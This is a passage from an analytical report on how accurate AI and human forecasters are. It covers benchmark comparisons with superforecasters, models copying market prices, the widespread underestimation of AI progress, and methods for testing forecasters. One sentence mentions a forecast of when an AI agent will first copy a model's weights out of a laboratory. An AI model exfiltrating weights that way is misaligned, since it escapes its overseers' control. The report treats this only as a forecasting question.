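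Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no language model had done before. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters, but the top three all came from one company, Torchcast, so the 17 are not independent successes. Their ranking was also preliminary, because new entries appear on that list after about ten days. But the Institute has checked how stable these early rankings are and expects many of the 17 to stay ahead.

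### A human baseline from 2024

About a week after the Institute's announcement, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The Institute had listed the same problem among its caveats, along with overlapping margins of error. The human sample is also small. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), 39 superforecasters took part, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026.

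Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters in the baseline worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work together and update, and the company cites a randomised trial in which teams beat individuals. This objection has some force, but the baseline is the median of many people's forecasts, so it already benefits from pooling, though not from discussion. AI systems also get only one forecast per market question.

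A group of superforecasters raised a different worry in a survey that the Institute published in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who pointed out that an AI will eventually pass the human mark by chance because new entries arrive every two weeks. That is a good reason not to read too much into whichever system is first, but it doesn't explain why so many systems are close to the top.

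The index can mislead too. In April, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August, they trailed Cassi's system 75.6 to 76.6, although no human forecast had changed. Dominus traced the drop to the conversion. Before applying the formula, the Institute adds back the market's average error over all resolved questions, and that average had risen by 37%.

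Reversing the conversion shows that the AI systems improved more than the index suggests. In April, the best one had a Brier score about 0.002 worse than the market's. In August, the best was 0.022 better. The superforecasters were 0.017 better throughout.

The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but seems not to have published any results by early December. If the superforecasters again forecast only once and alone, the new round will replace the old baseline but will not address the complaint about teamwork.

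### Bots against professionals

In FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, people and bots (automated forecasters) answer the same questions over the same months, so the human baseline is as recent as the bots' forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before mid-March. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. To compare with the professionals, it picked a team of ten bots based on their results on the other questions, so that no bot could make the team through luck on the shared ones.

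Metaculus combined the forecasts within each team, then compared the bot team's combined forecasts with the professionals'. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the professionals did better. The intervals up to spring 2026 are from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

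| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The bots would score roughly −20 if they gave 57% to outcomes that the professionals gave 70%, and roughly −0.26 if they gave those outcomes 69.8%. As late as mid-2025, Metaculus found no trend in the bots' favour, but nearly the whole gap had disappeared by the next comparison.

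Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. This is not strong evidence of a tie, because the interval calculated from the p-value (last row) is wider than the spring interval. The bots could be anywhere from about 7% worse to 6% better than the professionals, measured by the probability they gave to what happened.

The team result also doesn't show how individual forecasters differed. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring and four did in summer, when professionals still took six of the top ten places. The best spring bot on its own scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots lowered the score, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

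So a customer who buys one system can't assume it will be as accurate as the bot team. A funder who wants several opinions would probably do better to average forecasts from a few systems with good track records than from every tool on the market.

In spring, the bot team did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), and better on numerical ones (+3.47). This is weak evidence that bots are better with data and people with judgement, since there were only nine multiple-choice and 21 numerical questions. Metaculus also advises against giving the differences much weight.

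Metaculus also enters its own simple bots, which give a language model a news summary and one standard prompt. One of them won in early 2025. In spring 2026, for the first time, none reached the top ten. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model, if that model is already strong. In November, Alexander estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind specialised systems. The claim that AI has caught up with top forecasters therefore applies to a few purpose-built systems, and someone who asks a chatbot should expect less accurate forecasts.

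The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which bots and people compete as individuals. Preseen's system came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On August 20, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points. Two people were second and third with 621 and 588. Cassi's bot was fourth with 557, and a bot from the company Mantic was fifth with 533. Bots held five of the top ten places.

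de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares the Cup to an exhibition match and doesn't think it shows that bots are people's equals. This is a fairly cautious reading from someone who works with Preseen. A year earlier, the same writer had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

### How much comes from the market price

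ForecastBench's market questions come with a market price, recorded ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that several models were copying this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices. Of its 122 forecasts, 26 matched the price exactly, and the median difference was half a percentage point. Copying was enough to make it the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

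Most entrants would have scored better by copying the market price. Dominus compared 527 of them with that price and found that 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better, after correcting for multiple tests. The comparison is a little unfair to entrants because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which reflects ten more days of news than the price in the prompt. But copying the older price would still have scored 70.9 on the index, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than that.

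The two strongest entrants, Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, both beat the market when tested on their own without the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus considers it fair to omit the correction because other people had singled out these two entrants beforehand. That seems right for the superforecasters. But the Institute had singled out Cassi's system because it was doing so well on these same market questions, so its p-value probably overstates the evidence.

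Simple models score much higher on market questions when they have the market price. The Institute runs its own models on identical questions with and without it. Their typical score is 51.5 without the price, barely above the score for always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. The superforecasters also saw prices, and one wrote that the current figure of 36% seemed "about right".

Copying can't explain the very best results, since Cassi's 76.6 is well above 70.9. Its system might still start from the market price and make small, mostly correct adjustments, which is a useful skill but doesn't show how well the system would forecast without a price. There is no liquid market on whether a particular AI safety group will meet its goals by 2028, or on how a licensing law would affect the number of incidents. FutureEval is somewhat reassuring because it hides the professionals' forecasts, although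 a bot can presumably still look up a market on a similar question.

### Interest rates and Senate races

In July 2026, the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The backtest covered decisions from November 2024 onward, with controls to keep later information from the AI. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market. According to its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the AI relied heavily on market-based trackers. It also started from market probabilities for the September 2025 meeting.

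Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Fed's interest-rate decisions. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was for a time below 90%.

One such success is weak evidence. If the true chance was 92%, a forecaster who says 92% can expect a Brier score of 0.074, and one who says 100% can expect 0.08. The second forecaster is worse but will score better 92% of the time. A consistent record would be more convincing, but the Fed holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions.

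Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters with the prediction market Polymarket on 16 races. The superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.086 and Polymarket's is 0.101, assuming the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska. About 40% of the gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%. The superforecasters were also more confident than Polymarket about the winning Democrats in Ohio and Michigan. Races in different states tend to swing together, so the result is closer to one good forecast of the national mood than to 16 separate good forecasts.

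Both comparisons suggest that good human forecasters can sometimes improve on a market price. Cassi's score is some evidence that the best AI systems may now do so too, but the interest-rate test provides none. When a liquid market already covers a policy team's question, the AI's numerical forecast may add very little, though its written rationale could still be useful.

### Whether there is a ceiling

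In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance in the events, and skilled people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

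Some forecasting error is unavoidable, because even someone who knows that an event has a 30% chance can't know whether it will happen. But nobody knows the true chances of real events, so the gap between the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench and a perfect 100 could be mostly unavoidable or mostly room for improvement.

Extrapolating the trend has produced good forecasts so far. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores were improving by 0.016 a year. They projected parity for November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028, and the Institute announced parity in July. That same month, Astral Codex Ten extended a different trend and projected parity with top professionals in about six months. Informal judgement did worse. In the February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the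 median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

But parity with the superforecasters is a poor test of how accurate language models can become, because both sides can accept it. The current rate of improvement also can't continue indefinitely. If a forecaster started level with the superforecasters and its Brier score improved by 0.016 a year, it would reach a perfect score in about six years, which would require knowing the result of every close election in advance.

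de Neufville gives reasons to expect more progress. Some of the systems' faults look fixable, such as failing to read web pages that people can read. They can also do in half an hour the research that would take de Neufville a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's electoral board. On this view, people rely on judgement partly because a full analysis would take too long, and a machine doesn't need the shortcut.

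Warren Hatch of Good Judgment expects people to keep a role where data are sparse and conditions are changing, because machines are "by definition" backward-looking in those cases. That claim seems too strong for a system that reads current news, even if its base rates are old.

Neither the professionals nor the bots have probably reached the limit of achievable accuracy. In spring 2026, the professionals did better on 64% of the FutureEval questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the two teams were about equally accurate overall while giving different forecasts. Averaging their forecasts would therefore reduce the expected error, which would be impossible if either team were already at the limit. The improvement from averaging may be small, however. If the teams' forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, averaging improves the Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025,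 which is about two months of progress at the recent rate.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore not been refuted, though the evidence is closer to refuting it than when they made it. AI would refute it by consistently beating fresh human teams on geopolitical questions alone over several seasons. The main figures from ForecastBench and FutureEval can't show whether this has happened because they mix geopolitics with share prices, sport and company news.

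### What the record covers

Good Judgment complains that the answers to even ForecastBench's market questions are often too easy to look up. Its examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Many other questions were nearly settled when the forecasters saw them. According to Dominus, half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

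The FutureEval questions from spring 2026 all resolved between January and May. ForecastBench has longer ones, including whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, but it has been collecting forecasts only since 2024, so no forecast can have been scored more than about two and a half years after it was made. The long questions that have already resolved are also unrepresentative, because a question about whether something will happen by 2030 usually resolves early only if it happens. The early results therefore include too many surprises and too few cases where nothing changed.

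Some decisions about AI depend on questions within this range. A campaign group might need to know whether a bill will leave committee by June, or a company whether a rival will announce a stock-market listing this quarter. Both questions have clear outcomes, plenty of public information and many precedents. A decision-maker has good grounds to treat a leading system's forecast on such questions as about as reliable as a top professional's.

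There is much less evidence about how accurately these forecasters can predict whether a grant will meet a milestone at the end of 2028. The horizon is longer than most of those tested, and there may be little public information about a small organisation. The decisive facts may also not be public for questions about a rival company's unreleased models or a government's private negotiating position. Benchmark questions are almost entirely about what will happen, so they give little evidence of how well forecasters can predict what a licensing law would change. Forecasts of AI progress need separate treatment because their record is poor.

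The distant and unprecedented treaty between the US and China falls well outside the systems' track record. The forecast for it is also very low, and low probabilities are hard to check with an average Brier score. If the true chance is 1%, a system that forecasts 3% scores only 0.0004 worse on average than one that forecasts 1%. That difference is smaller than the gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems on ForecastBench, which is itself too small to distinguish from chance. But someone deciding whether to fund the campaign might care a great deal whether the chance is 1% or 3%, and no leaderboard can yet show which systems can distinguish the two.

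## How well anyone has forecast AI progress

An AI company deciding when to secure its models, or a government deciding how soon it needs a law, has to guess how fast AI will advance. Forecasters who do well on elections and interest rates have done much worse on AI. They have mostly underestimated progress, especially in mathematics, coding and revenue, though some forecasts came close and a few were too high.

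### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some of the 172 questions covered only the next few years, and 38 had known outcomes by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened in AI.

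| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models drove all four results, so a single surprise about the pace of progress could explain every miss. Treating the outcomes as unrelated therefore overstates the case against the superforecasters, whose probabilities would then imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But even if the outcomes were linked, all four together can't be likelier than the least likely one, which leaves at most a 2.3% chance under the superforecasters' probabilities and 8.6% under the experts'. Bad luck is thus an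 unlikely explanation for the superforecasters' misses, and only slightly more plausible for the experts'.

Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their misses on AI either. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. In these comparisons, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect optimism about their own fields.

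Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The medians of many people's forecasts were much more accurate than individual forecasts, but they still didn't beat the trend rule.

### Eighteen months of misses

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Many came from the monthly surveys that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. The panel includes more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public.

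| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
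| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical forecast missed by more than the table shows. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in that scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts.

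Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promised in six months took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record. By September 2026, it had counted four misses among five settled predictions, including that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are presumably bolder than most, and counts a prediction as a miss even if it comes true eight months late.

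Todd also chose which forecasts to score, starting with one of his own articles that critics had called hype. But the panel's organisers found the same pattern. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five of them, which makes the miss a little less dramatic.

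The next spring, the panel forecast how long a software task AI could handle. The evaluator METR measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

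### Five per cent for a Millennium Problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous mathematical problems, called the Millennium Problems. By 2025, only one had been solved, without any contribution from AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve another that year.

On September 8, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a Millennium Prize problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) says about 10,000 agents worked on it, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. By early December, AI-assisted work had solved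 several of the Millennium Prize problems.

One miss at 5% proves little, because events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But earlier forecasts were also low. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. When the expert panel answered a similar question in August and September 2025, the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

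Many of the low forecasters in that survey explained their numbers by pointing out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That is 4% a year, so the 5% forecast from summer 2026 was close to what someone who knew nothing about AI would have said. Some thought AI would need entirely new designs before it could develop new concepts. The high forecasters often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that a solution might be a year to a year and a half away. He was roughly right, as a different company produced one after 20 months.

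But some of the forecasts were low because the panel counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute accepted the solution, which cannot happen until two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he put 2027 at just 2% because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. His 2% will almost certainly score well, since the Clay Institute cannot accept a proof from September 2026 before September 2028. A policymaker who read it as a forecast of what AI could do by 2027 would have made a serious mistake. The summer forecast presumably used a looser definition, because under the two-year rule the chance for 2026 was already practically zero.

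Outsiders also lacked some of the relevant facts. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the company began its attempt on September 1 after hearing rumours of other solutions and seeing a "step change" in an unreleased model. The agents had their answer about 88 hours later. Two mathematicians had made a breakthrough on August 15, after almost a year of working on related problems with AI tools, and credit is now disputed. A forecaster relying on public sources in July could not have known about the breakthrough or the model's performance.

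### Where forecasts were close or too high

The best evidence on the other side comes from a survey in which AI Digest asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast that year's AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared the median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
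| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

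(Two rows show two starting levels because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.)

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Including the almost exact ones, four of the five results were above the median forecast. That would happen at least 19% of the time if each result were equally likely to fall above or below it, so it isn't much evidence of bias.

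These forecasters were unusual, though. Most heard about the survey from AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. In January 2025 or earlier, they forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. Seven months later, Todd predicted only 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the expert panel predicted less. The two surveys may have counted results differently, but the contrast suggests that forecasting a benchmark a year ahead was possible and the choice of forecasters mattered a lot.

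The AI Digest group did worse on real-world effects. It gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", and OpenAI did. A model could reach "high" either by inventing new threats or by giving novices meaningful help. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to do the first, and respondents wrongly expected them to fail at the second too. The group gave 60% and 65% chances that the ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own would rise, and both did.

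Forecasters most underestimated progress in mathematics, difficult coding and security skills, and growth in company revenue. They overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

Forecasters underestimated progress on FrontierMath, but that doesn't justify raising every forecast that mentions AI. For example, a funder can't use it to justify raising the 1% forecast for a treaty between the US and China to 5%. That forecast depends on politics and public attention, and forecasters are known to have overestimated public attention.

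### Few tests of the machines

There is very little evidence on how well language-model forecasters predict AI progress. In the clearest case, the Millennium forecast, the AI systems made the same mistake as the people. The models in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* also forecast AI progress, but predicting the curve of a single training run is a much narrower task than predicting what AI will be able to do next year.

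Metaculus' tournaments include some questions about AI, but the overall scores combine them with questions on other topics. FutureSearch has forecast when an AI agent will first copy a model's weights out of a laboratory, but the median date is in 2028, so it may be years before anyone can score the forecast.

Forecasters also seem to have underestimated progress in forecasting itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus users in July 2026 gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Metaculus Cup, and a month later a bot was in first place. That lead didn't guarantee a win, but it made the 15% forecast look worse.

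A system's tie with professional forecasters, such as the summer result that Wilson reports, is therefore weak evidence of how well it forecasts AI capabilities. Language-model forecasters read what people have published, including surveys that underestimated AI progress, so they probably share much of the human bias. They could be better than people at extrapolating a trend even when the result seems implausible, but nobody seems to have shown this.

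### Why the forecasts were too low

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere suggests that skilled forecasters formed habits when the world was changing more slowly. Forecasters who follow the rule "things will change more slowly than you think" get better scores on short-term questions. They may then apply the rule to AI without noticing where it came from.

Scoring can also reward forecasters for a long time for predicting no change. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who always says 0% scores better than one who correctly says 2%, and there is a 67% chance that it won't happen in the first 20 years. So a long run of correct "no change" forecasts is weak evidence that change is impossible. The Millennium forecasts fit this explanation well, because their base rate came from 25 years in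 which AI could contribute nothing.

Another explanation is that people extend exponential trends as straight lines, a mistake Todd admits to making. If a benchmark score starts at 2% and doubles each year, it reaches 32% after four years. Someone who sees the first rise, from 2% to 4%, and expects two more points a year will forecast only 10% for that date. People can also make the opposite mistake, because no score can exceed 100% and progress usually slows near the top. Some people who overestimated SWE-Bench Verified had reasoned that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, but the best score was already 72% by then and the steep part was nearly over.

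Old data also caused some of the errors. The revenue question in the AI Digest survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, about 3.4 times the starting figure given in the survey. The same growth from the correct starting figure gives almost $22 billion, so the old data accounts for about $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8 times in one year, which few people expected.

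A language model has a similar problem because its training data end months before anyone uses it. A web search can supply the latest benchmark score, but it may not correct the model's estimate of how fast scores usually rise, which comes from thousands of older documents.

Chance explains Todd's misses better than their number suggests, because ten misses with the same cause are more like one piece of bad luck than ten. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure it would stay fast. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. If the slow trend led to a score of 20% and the fast one to 60%, a forecaster who thought both equally likely might reasonably say 40%. Forecasts made this way would all be too low if the fast trend continued.

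However, this works much better for early 2025 than for later. By April 2026, the faster trend had lasted about two years, and the panel's forecasts for task length were still too low. Those misses were probably due more to habit and old base rates than to luck, though one unusually good model also contributed. Forecasters are at least adjusting. In the spring survey, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's long-run impact by more than experts did, and their median date for AI handling eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts.

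### Whether success elsewhere should count

Some people who work on AI safety think nobody should defer to superforecasters about AI. They argue that deference requires a good record in the same field, so a record in geopolitics doesn't count. Superforecasters' record on AI is poor. They also rely on base rates, such as how rarely new technologies have caused disasters, which are useless if AI is more like the arrival of a more intelligent species than like an ordinary technology. The same argument applies to a language-model forecaster whose good scores come from questions about elections and share prices.

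But the alternative to relying on superforecasters has no proven record either. Forecasting the effects of AI requires judgment about technology, regulation, business and politics, and nobody has a tested record in all of them. A good record on benchmarks is good evidence that someone can forecast benchmarks, but it doesn't show that they are right about the chance of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. People who dismiss the superforecasters also usually end up trusting their own opinions more, which is not a neutral choice.

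Expertise in AI also helps less than the argument implies. Experts beat superforecasters on the 2022 benchmarks, but the experts' median forecast for a Millennium Problem by 2030 was 20.4%, and the superforecasters' was 20.5%. In the AI Digest survey, three people from the group behind *AI 2027* came 10th, 16th and 41st out of about 400, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Those are impressive results, but respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better overall than those who expected it later.

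The critics seem right about forecasts of AI capabilities, where the track record is relevant and poor. Their case is weaker for forecasts of how quickly businesses will adopt AI or whether a bill will pass, because these depend more on ordinary institutions. Even for capabilities, a poor record is a reason to adjust the forecast and widen its range, since anyone who ignores the forecast completely still needs another estimate.

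### When to start an 18-month project

Suppose an AI company needs 18 months to protect its model weights from a well-funded thief, and wants to finish before its models can help a novice make a biological weapon. It will accept up to a 20% chance that the models gain this ability first. A forecaster gives a 15% chance that they gain it within 18 months.

If the chance is the same every month, the probability that the capability has arrived after *t* months is

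1 − (1 − p)^(t/18),

where p is the chance for the full 18 months. With p at 15%, the probability reaches 20% after about 25 months. The company could therefore wait seven months before starting.

Suppose the company looks at 20 past AI milestones that similar forecasters gave about a 15% chance, and finds that eight of them (40%) arrived in time. With p at 40%, the probability reaches 20% after only eight months, so the company should have started ten months ago.

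| Chance within 18 months | Time until the probability reaches 20% | Latest start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 25 months | In 7 months |
| 20% | 18 months | Today |
| 25% | 14 months | 4 months ago |
| 40% | 8 months | 10 months ago |
| 70% | 3 months | 15 months ago |

The company can decide to start today without being sure of the 40%, because any correction that raises the forecast from 15% to at least 20% is reason enough to start, and the record of misses easily supports a correction that large. Starting today is enough if the figure is 20%, but at 40% the company would still face a 40% chance of being late, so it should also protect the most sensitive files in the first few months or delay training its next model.

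The 40% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 20 milestones. If the milestones were independent, eight out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate of about 20% to 60%. But one jump in AI ability can bring several milestones forward together, so they are not independent and the real range is wider.

Correcting too far can also do harm. A company that raised the figure to 70% might decide that an 18-month project was hopeless and settle for a three-month patch. If the capability then took three years to arrive, the company would be left with weak protection even though it had time to finish the longer project. It might also have taken staff away from testing its models for the same danger.

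Forecasters may have already corrected for past misses, in which case the company would be correcting twice. Todd says he had fixed his two main mistakes by the end of 2025, and the superforecasters have since revised their views upward. People who expect fast progress can also overshoot. On RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, the *AI 2027* group's worst forecasts were too high. A correction that fits superforecasters in 2022 could therefore be far too large for a system updated last month. To find out, the company would need that system's own recent misses.

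## Testing a forecaster before relying on it

The best evidence about a forecaster is its record on questions like the ones it will answer. A vendor's published scores often cover other subjects, shorter periods or an older version of the system, so a funder or policy team may need to run its own test. Most of the work is picking suitable questions and keeping the answers away from the forecaster.

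### Choose questions like the decision

If a funder wants to know whether AI safety projects will meet their milestones within 18 months, it should test the forecaster on questions with a similar subject and time span, and with outcomes that are about as rare.

Subject matters because one model can do well on some topics and badly on others. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without web access. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onward, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 in geopolitics and 0.205 in sport. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same geopolitics questions. There were only 34 of these geopolitics questions, so the exact figures mean little, but an overall average would not have shown the difference.

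Test questions should require the same kind of reasoning as the decision, as well as cover the same topic. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) had expert forecasters review 130 of the worst forecasts by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent. The experts found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24, often about whether political or business leaders would do what they had announced. For example, the agent gave a 72% probability to a nationwide strike by Nigerian university staff, largely because the union's president had said there would be "no going back". At the same press conference, the union had left the decision open, and it later signed a deal with the government. Forecasts about treaties and safety pledges require the same kind of judgement, so a test for AI strategy should include many questions about announced plans.

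A tester can measure how quickly accuracy falls over longer time spans by asking for forecasts of the same milestone at three, six, 12 and 18 months. This method is borrowed from ForecastBench, in which Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of the same event at eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

Forecasts of rare events need a separate score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% on all the other questions, for an average Brier score of 0.125 (lower is better). A second gives 5% on every rare-event question but improves its score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15. Its average is about 0.10, so it ranks higher, although a team worried about theft of model weights would want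 the first forecaster.

### Prefer live questions to backtests

In a live test, the forecaster answers before anyone knows the outcome, so testing 18-month forecasts takes 18 months. By then the vendor will probably have replaced the system. A backtest gives results the same day, but leakage can make a poor forecaster look excellent.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a tester uses the question in a 2025 backtest because the answer is known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be deduced this way. Testers can avoid the problem by using only questions for which either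 answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Search results can leak later information in less obvious ways. Search engines let users exclude pages after a given date, but site owners update old pages without changing the date. The ranking also reflects later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, though few people outside China had heard of it then. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of the search results in their backtests contained later information. If those leaks were spread evenly, a forecaster that read 40 results would have a 49% chance of seeing at least one.

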